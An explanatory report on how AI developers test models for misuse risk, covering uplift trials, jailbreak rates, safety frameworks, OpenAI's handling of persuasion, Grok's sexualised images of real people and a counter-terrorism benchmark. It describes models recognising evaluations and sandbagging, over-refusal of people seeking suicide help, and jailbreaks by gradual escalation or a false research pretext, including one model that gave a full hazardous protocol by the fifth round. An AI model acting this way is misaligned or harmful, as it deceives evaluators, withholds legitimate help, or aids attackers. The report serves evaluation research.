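# AI misuse that safety evaluations miss, and how it is governed in the meantime

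## What misuse evaluations test and what decisions rest on them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Examples include having a chatbot write letters to defraud pensioners and asking it for help with a nerve agent. Misuse differs from misalignment, where an AI system itself acts against what its developer intended. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models before release to find out how much they would help people who intend harm. These tests are called evaluations, or evals. Decisions that depend on them include whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Companies' public commitments now rely on these tests too. In late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White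 House document committing to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

A misuse evaluation starts from a threat model, which is a stated account of who would cause which harm, by which steps, and where the AI model would help. One threat model might describe a lone amateur trying to make a toxin, and another might describe a state laboratory that already knows how to make it but is stuck on one hard problem. These threat models call for different tests because only the amateur needs basic instruction. In both cases, evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI model than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine. An alarming answer gives no uplift if the same text is on the first page of search results.

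Testers then run two kinds of evaluation. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, usually with its refusals switched off or reduced, because a refusal would hide the ability. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop a user from getting dangerous help. An input that gets past these safeguards is a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. So one capability evaluation covers both products, but each needs its own safeguard evaluation.

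### How testers work

The cheapest method is an automated question set. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, put 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry to twelve commercial models. A set like this gives every model the same test and costs little to run again on the next release. But a high score mostly reflects broad knowledge of science, because only 304 of the questions dealt with a specific hazard and the rest covered the ordinary science that a person would need first. On those 304 alone, the ranking stayed much the same, but most scores fell and a different model came first, by a margin too small to be meaningful.

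Expert red-teaming gets closer to what an attacker does. Specialists pose as malicious users and try to get dangerous help from the model through misleading instructions, role-play or repetition. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Google DeepMind using such teams alongside automated tests, and OpenAI doing much the same. Some developers also pay outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a bug bounty with hundreds of participants, which rewards anyone who finds a jailbreak of concern. Anthropic acknowledges there that it may in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it can simulate this way.

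Measuring uplift requires knowing what people could have done without the model, which quizzes and red teams don't show. In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. The strictest version assigns them at random, as one laboratory trial with biology novices did. Developers often run looser studies. In Anthropic's account of its Mythos 5.2 study, quoted by thezvi, experts worked on demanding scenarios with the model's help, and graders then estimated how long the work would have taken without it. The estimate was 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours unaided. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are informative, but the comparison with unaided work relies on people's guesses.

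### From a score to a release

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do at given results. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A framework's tracked categories are the types of risk for which it sets tests and thresholds, and they usually include biological weapons. Within a tracked category, the framework names a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger protection. Frameworks and laws often also set a severity threshold, the amount of harm below which they do not count a risk as catastrophic.

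In outline, the developer tests the model and compares the results with the threshold. If the model falls clearly short, the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, or the developer cannot rule that out, the developer either adds protections before release or holds the model back. These protections can include training the model to decline certain tasks for the general public, or screening requests with classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag dangerous content. They can also include trusted access, which limits the most dangerous abilities to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

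In practice, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a lot of judgement. As Zvi Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy since version 3 relies on flexibility and on the company making a strong argument that risk is low, and the company can rewrite the policy at any time. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a sharper version of this complaint. It found that developers often report strong performance on biological and cyber tests without explaining why such results indicate safety.

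### What has to hold for a clean result to reassure

Suppose the tests go well and find nothing. It is natural to move from there to "release is acceptable", but the move needs help. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, argued that safety cases built on evaluations rest on assumptions which developers should state and defend openly. For misuse, at least these have to be true:

1. The developer chose the right harms to test for.
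2. The score tracks real danger.
3. The thing tested is the thing people will use.
4. It will not change afterwards.
5. Someone will act on the result.

The requirement that someone act matters even when test results are clean. A rule of releasing only after clean tests protects the public only if a bad result would have stopped or changed the release, and if later warnings reach someone willing and able to respond.

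The inference depends on all five assumptions holding together, so it is weaker than it seems. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. The 90% is invented for illustration and real assumptions are hardly independent, but moderate confidence in each assumption still leaves rather little confidence in the conclusion. Each case in the following sections breaks one of these assumptions, and showing that the tests were well run does little to fix that.

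Even a well-run test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the safeguards fail less than about once in a thousand attempts. (As a rule of thumb, divide three by the number of trials.) That is a respectable bound, but at that rate about a thousand in a million attempts would still succeed.

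The larger limitation is that the bound covers only attempts like those tested. The calculation treats the 3,000 attempts as a random sample of the attempts that matter, but attackers don't choose theirs from the testers' set. If all 3,000 were single messages in English, the testers have no bound for a conversation that builds up over an hour or a request in another language. Running 30,000 more single messages in English would lower the bound but still not extend it to those cases.

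Most safeguards sometimes fail even against familiar attacks, and repeated attempts make a failure more likely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in attacking AI models, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In a report of 17 November 2026, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9% for requests about biological ones. If an attacker makes 50 attempts to get help with chemical weapons, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.986 to the 50th power, or 49%. That leaves about a 51% chance of at least one success, meaning an answer that the safeguards should have stopped, not a working weapon.

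Attempts are probably not independent, though, and assuming they are could understate or overstate an attacker's chances. An attacker learns from refusals, so the fiftieth attempt may well be better than the first. Suppose instead that one person in seventy knows a trick that always works and everyone else knows nothing useful. The average would still be about 1.4% per attempt, but the person with the trick would need only one try, and 50 tries would not help anyone else. Results from Gray Swan's public competitions suggest that success varies widely between people. Participants broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times in 5.7 million messages, a rate of 2.8%, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If every message had had the same independent 2.8% chance, three quarters of participants would have succeeded after sending 50 messages each, and the average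 participant sent over 1,200. Part of the explanation must be that many people gave up after a few messages, so the totals cannot separate skill from persistence. Either way, the average rate describes very few participants, because most never succeeded and those who did averaged about 133 breaks each.

### What a careful test leaves out

Jin and colleagues state the limits of their FUSE suite. Their threat model has an attacker with general scientific literacy but no expertise, who reaches a commercial model through its programming interface and has no laboratory. They exclude tampering with a model's training, attacks on the tools and software around it, images and other media, agents that work on their own for long periods, and the actual harm that follows once people have the model. The threat model therefore leaves out trained chemists, hacking crews that leave an agent running for a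 week, and anyone who alters an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change it, and nobody can recall it.

These exclusions are acceptable, since every test needs a boundary. Most developers describe theirs less clearly. But it is a mistake to treat a lack of findings in an untested area as evidence that the area is safe.

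When scoring the suite, the researchers counted empty replies as refusals, and for one model up to 78.6% of turns came back empty. Empty replies often come from a filter that the company runs in front of the model, so a good score may reflect the filter, which the company could change without changing the model. An AI model graded the answers, and its scores were higher than those of three human experts by 23.8 points for resistance to pressure and 18.4 points for harmfulness of content, on 100-point scales. It preserved the experts' ordering reasonably well, so Jin and colleagues sensibly use it to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. A regulator could therefore use the suite to judge which of two models resists better, but not whether either is safe enough to release.

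Anthropic's post of 13 November 2026 on building evaluations also questions what developers choose to measure. It discusses "safety evals", which measure how likely a model is to contribute to harm rather than what it is able to do, and are therefore close to safeguard evaluations. The post warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* sets out the post's main criticisms, one of which concerns refusal rates. A model that refuses every question touching on suicide gets a perfect score on a refusal test, even though it has refused people who needed to know where to find help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details, so it recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful compliance.

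A regulator who assessed misuse risk only by how often a model refused would also miss how harmful its answers were when it complied. In the FUSE results, models that resisted pressure better did not give less usable content when they did comply.

In the post, Anthropic also criticizes tests that consist of one message, because people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Jin and colleagues recorded this happening when their automated attacker pressed the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for five rounds. The model refused a hazardous request in the first round with a 20-character reply, which a single-message test would have recorded as a refusal, but by the fifth round it had supplied a complete working protocol.

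The people who build the tests already knew this. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) called many existing test suites limited as indicators of capability or safety. Since then, the results have come to carry more weight in decisions.

### Tests that models recognise

A capability evaluation assumes that a model is performing as well as it can. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, puts this assumption in doubt because the model may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found models that, in some scenarios, recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. It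 also discusses sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. A model might do this of its own accord or because a person instructed it to. Instructed sandbagging is a particular concern for misuse because it would let someone hide a dangerous ability from evaluators.

Developers do look for sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had a model check them for sandbagging or refusals. Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, criticized the check because it depends on sandbagging showing up at least sometimes in a model's written reasoning. He expected that to stop being true at about the point where it started to matter. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. Neither position has much direct evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that its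 ways of measuring awareness are imperfect.

A score can also come out too low because testers didn't get the model's best work out of it. Doing so, which testers call elicitation, takes good instructions, suitable tools and repeated tries. Testers who skimp on these under-elicit the model and report less ability than a determined user would find, especially an attacker who has months to work and no release date to meet. The post on company reports claims that developers routinely under-elicit their models and disclose too little for outsiders to judge how much difference it makes.

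Sometimes a tester's prompts do not reach the model being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and blocked flagged prompts from reaching the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, and that only a separate log entry recorded the switch. Flagged prompts sent through the programming interface were refused. An outside evaluator who overlooked the log could have published a score for Fable 5 that partly measured a different model. The procedure was a fair test of the product, since ordinary users would meet the same classifiers, but it was almost worthless as a test of what the model could do in the fields that matter most.

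The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do in the world. Researchers who spoke to NPR expect the gap to grow. Anka Reuel of Stanford University pointed out that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation at every step. Efforts to make testing safer may also widen the gap a little. After incidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access, which real attackers have.

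### The case for testing anyway

Misuse evaluations find weaknesses that developers can fix. Jin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 scored 97 out of 100 for its defences in biology but 82 in chemistry, although its chemistry knowledge was stronger. Without the test, nobody would have had a reason to look for that gap. Tests also show differences between models that would otherwise look alike. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. The methods are also improving. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met a goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers as all its bug-bounty participants together, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

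Misuse is also arguably easier to test for than misalignment. A red-teamer can do what a malicious user would do, through the same interface, and a chemist can then judge, at least roughly, whether the response would help someone make a weapon. To test for misalignment, evaluators have to establish how a system would act when it believes that nobody is checking, which is difficult because the test is itself a check. In a review of alignment assessments published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, the author was unsure that present methods would reliably catch a misaligned model a year later. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had complained that many tests for scheming, meaning a model's hidden pursuit of its own ends, relied on anecdote and lacked control conditions.

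This advantage has limits. Sandbagging would invalidate a test for weapons knowledge as surely as a test for scheming. People who misuse models also read about the safeguards and adapt to them, and no red team can represent everyone who will try to get around them. Developers therefore keep monitoring for misuse after release. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation straight after replying. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the share of real misuse that the method catches is unknown. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

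Decision-makers must choose whether to act before the evidence is precise, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on thin evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people exposed to a danger that has already arrived. An interim measure is a rule or practice adopted while the size of a risk, or the right way to control it, is still unknown. Anthropic took one in 2025 when it activated AI Safety Level 3, a package of stronger security and filtering, out of concern that its models might help someone make a biological weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the tests then in use and found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop such weapons. It still judged the precautions largely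 justified, because the tests had shown that the danger was plausible and were too easy to show much more.

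## Persuasion and sexual images, two harms below the catastrophic threshold

A clean test result is reassuring only if the developer tested for the right harms. Developers choose which harms to test for when they write their safety frameworks, largely by asking how bad the worst outcome could be. A harm below the severity threshold gets no capability threshold and no required test, however common it becomes. Most frameworks omit conventional weapons, for example. Persuasion and sexualised images of real people are two other cases, both well documented in public sources. OpenAI tracked persuasion for sixteen months and then stopped. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, did not list sexualised images among the risks in its framework, and Grok's users made them in very large numbers.

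### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the company's safety framework, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace at almost no cost. A low-level model was about as persuasive as a poor article. A medium-level model matched typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high-level model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-level model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

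OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower. In a post that appears in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, chief executive Sam Altman said he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, listed a dramatic gain in the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion among its possible "tripwires" for AI, alongside help with weapons of mass destruction.

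OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked categories four months after that proposal. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI explained that the framework was for risks that meet this definition and that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of these risks need solutions at the level of society. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said it would instead handle persuasion risks through the Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

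This explains less than it seems to, because the threshold was already high when persuasion was on the list. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". In 2025 it kept the dollar figure and changed "many individuals" to thousands. It also introduced five criteria for tracking a risk: the risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable, at that scale or cost, with older tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable".

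OpenAI's wording suggests that persuasion failed the severity criterion. The requirement of instantaneous or irremediable harm looks at least as hard to meet, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. Measurability would be an odd reason to drop the category, because OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached medium, one level below high, at which the old rule barred release. OpenAI dropped the category at that point, though no document shows that the prospect of a barred release influenced the decision.

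At the same time, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from the tracked list to a new group of research categories and promised to keep developing threat models and tests for them. The framework included no such promise for persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, wrote in their headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, which slightly overstates the change. OpenAI kept studying persuasion and acting against influence operations, but it no longer had a published threshold for persuasion at which it would hold back a model.

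### How persuasive the models were

While persuasion was not on the list, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities measured it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint since revised, reports four experiments that compared how well AI models and skilled humans persuaded 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations.

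In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Software assigned each participant at random to a human or an AI model, and nobody told them which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, people who talked to the persuading models moved by about 13 points. The models included OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, along with versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. Every group of humans did worse:

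| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinal of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

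The AI models lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when restricted, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across both humans and models. Accuracy mattered much less, because participants could hardly tell false claims from true ones. This helps anyone planning a disinformation campaign, since software can produce many claims at very low cost.

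In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, participants gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

A follow-up in September 2026 makes these results less alarming. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long written discussion, and few voters would spend fifteen minutes in one with a stranger.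 Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

On OpenAI's 2023 scale, a model that beats elite debaters is above medium, which required only that it match a typical person. It is hard to say whether such a model is high, which required it to match a country-wide change agent. That presumably means reaching millions of people and changing their minds for longer than a few months, and the experiments tested neither. They don't support a rating of critical, which required persuading people to act against their own interest, because giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly counts as that. The models probably fell between medium, at which the old rule allowed release, and high, at which it did not. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to choose between the two ratings and publish the answer.

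### The return under another name

OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", one of four risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI defines the category as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. The new document's severity threshold is also far lower than the one in the company's own framework. The risks covered by the new document include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

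Harmful manipulation is in the document because the EU's Code of Practice names it as a risk that developers must address. The lower threshold does not explain its return, since an influence operation is not much more likely to kill 51 people in a single incident than to kill thousands.

OpenAI's new document covers manipulation in less detail than the other risks. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. It gives no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is so new, though OpenAI had published a four-level scale for this risk in 2023. OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may suit influence operations better than testing before it. That may well be right, but OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk partly by reviewing its tiers, and manipulation has none. OpenAI has not changed its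 own list either. When it published the new document, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Andrew Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats persuasion as an "orphan risk", one that may matter a great deal to society but gets little attention from the companies' safety programmes. Maynard compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He had worked on an earlier version of the paper with Anthropic's Fable 5, then rewrote it himself. He concludes that four filters determine which risks tend to survive when companies write their own lists: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. In the ordinary sense of these words, a risk is likelier to stay on the list if tests can measure it, if its worst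 case is enormous, if outsiders can check how the company handles it, and if handling it does not put the company behind its rivals. Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

The severity filter fits OpenAI's own account, but persuasion passed that filter in 2023, when the threshold was nearly as high. Something else must have changed, even if it was only how strictly OpenAI applied the filter.

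Difficulty of measurement does not explain well why persuasion was dropped from the list. OpenAI had a scale for persuasion and used it, and Hackenburg and colleagues later showed that outsiders could measure the ability with some precision. Nobody can measure well the step from a shifted opinion to a stolen election, but the step from a biology score to a death is also uncertain, and biology stayed on the list. Difficulty of measurement is also a poor reason to stop evaluating a risk. Oxford's AIGI (2025), a research group on AI governance, reported on a meeting about risk tiers that recommended systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative methods fail.

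The argument about auditability is stronger. An outsider would have struggled to check whether a model was as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, and would struggle more now that OpenAI publishes no tiers for manipulation.

Competitive cost is the filter that invites suspicion, and the hardest to establish. A company can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and lose few customers. Persuasive writing, from job applications to advertising, is a large part of what customers pay for, so a high rating would have been expensive. But other companies under similar pressure included the category. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and NVIDIA's covers persuasion and manipulation. If competitive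 cost were decisive, Google DeepMind should have dropped the category too. Maynard's filters describe fairly well which risks tend to be left out, but they do not establish why OpenAI dropped this one in April 2025.

### Grok's images of real people

METR's December 2025 comparison also records what xAI had committed to just before the company's own trouble began. xAI's Risk Management Framework covered loss of control and malicious use, including cyber weapons and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set quantitative thresholds, which most of the other companies' frameworks did not emphasise. METR's summary of the framework includes nothing about sexual images. This was normal, as Cohere's is the only one of the twelve frameworks for which METR lists a sexual harm, the sexual exploitation of children.

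In the last days of December 2025, users of X, xAI's social network, began replying to other people's photographs by asking Grok to undress the people in them or put them in bikinis. Grok complied and posted the results publicly, often underneath the original picture. Most of the people pictured were women.

Two estimates of the scale appeared in January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in eleven days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images over nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The two estimates amount to roughly 190 and 140 sexualised images a minute.

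The number of people whose pictures Grok altered against their will is unknown, and neither figure measures it. The campaign group included photorealistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and it did not look at the requests behind the images. Its total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist, and some users will have edited photographs of themselves. But even if only one image in a hundred was a real person's picture altered against their will, the lower estimate would still give 18,000 such images in nine days.

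xAI already had a rule against some of this. Its acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. In later tests, Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another, often with a warning that the person pictured did not consent. In the first round they still got sexualised images from 45 of 55 requests.

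Regulators acted faster than they usually do. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. All of them relied on laws about platforms, consumers or sexual offences that were unrelated to xAI's safety framework.

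The EU then amended its AI law too, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the act bans AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the images spread across X. Such bans apply regardless of how a model scores on tests for weapons or hacking.

### The case for a severity threshold, and the reply

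OpenAI defended its high bar in a footnote to the 2025 framework, saying that it wants the most severe risks to receive attention in proportion to their size and that it has other safety measures for smaller harms. Testing effort is scarce, and experts working on an uplift study might otherwise be looking for a way round the safeguards on biological weapons. The survey behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also gives some support for putting weapons first. Experts estimated how much harm different AI risks would do in ten areas, including privacy and democratic norms as well as physical injury, and predicted the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation.

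A capability evaluation for persuasion might tell a company little that it could act on. All the leading models write persuasively, and a company could not remove the ability without spoiling the product. Much of the harm also depends on how many people a campaign can reach, which a test before release does not show. Staff who find and close the accounts behind influence operations may well prevent more harm than staff who measure whether the newest model is slightly more persuasive than the last.

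One difficulty with this defence is how the thresholds count harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model helps fraudsters take $500 from each of two million people. The losses total $1 billion, the same sum as in the Frontier Governance Framework, but that threshold refers to a single incident and these losses come from two million. Grok's images fall even further short of this kind of threshold, because three million of them, or thirty million, would add up to no deaths and hardly any property damage. Calling such a harm small is a little misleading, since the thresholds are in deaths and dollars, and neither measures what happens to a schoolgirl whose classmates pass round a fake nude picture of her.

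Maynard grants that the "other measures" OpenAI used to handle persuasion outside the framework were real, but calls them discretionary because the company published no thresholds, committed to no response in advance, and left no versioned public record of its thinking. Outsiders can see that a usage policy exists but not how often it fails. xAI's policy was clear enough on paper, but outsiders could not have predicted from it that Grok would post well over a hundred sexualised images a minute.

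Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that companies were talking about existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which already kills people, so her complaint covers more than lesser harms. It would be unfair to conclude that testing for biological weapons caused companies to neglect other risks. Nobody has shown, for example, that xAI overlooked its image editor because its staff were focused on those tests.

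Scarcity is a weak excuse in the Grok case. The image editor's capabilities were already obvious, so it didn't need a capability evaluation. It lacked a safeguard evaluation, and a simple one would have been enough. A few testers with photographs of themselves could have found the failure in an afternoon, much as the Reuters reporters did. Companies could reserve their expensive capability tests for catastrophic risks and still publish how often their safeguards fail against the most common kinds of abuse.

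Publication alone would not have been enough. By early January, xAI didn't need a test to find the problem because Grok was posting the images on the company's own network. Yet xAI did not announce a block on such edits for all users until the middle of the month. A tracked category would have helped only if xAI had also committed to switching the feature off and then done so.

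## Conventional attacks and the Canadian school shooting

Most safety frameworks leave out guns and homemade bombs, although terrorists use them far more than any weapon the frameworks cover. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Terrorists kill thousands of people a year with these weapons, as Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies notes in *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense. By comparison, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and no terrorist has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear attack.

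Developers mostly classify dangerous help by type of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber), which leaves out rifles and pipe bombs. Conventional attacks also tend to fall below the severity threshold. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, while the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is in the thousands. The US government's testing agreements with the major developers have a similar scope, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

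Companies forbid this kind of misuse. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit violence and weapons development, and its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training models to refuse instructions that could meaningfully enable violence. But no test result on conventional attacks would require OpenAI to hold a model back.

A capability evaluation would be of limited use here anyway, because any model that can teach chemistry can also provide some information about explosives, and any model that can organise a conference could help plan an attack. A safeguard evaluation is more useful because it tests whether the model will help someone who wants to hurt people.

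### A test of willingness to help

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting the internet, ran a safeguard evaluation of this kind in July 2026. For the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The requests covered 26 of the 152 types of terrorist misuse on its list. Each was a single typed question, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. The testers worded each request three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's question.

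The models refused outright in 57% of responses. Another 15% began with a warning that the request was dangerous but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the opening lines would have counted those as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72%.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was identical. Someone planning an attack would have good reason to lie about their purpose, so the higher figure is probably the better estimate of how often models would comply with an attacker's requests.

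Results also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of those about operational security (avoiding detection), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. This is plausible because a request for bomb-making instructions is recognisable from its wording, while a question about keeping a group's messages private could come from a journalist or a trade union.

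Most people use a closed model that its developer runs and monitors, but 23 of the 27 models tested were open-weight and some were small. These averages therefore don't show how often popular chatbots fail. The safety ranking did not divide neatly between open and closed models, though. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from an institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind.

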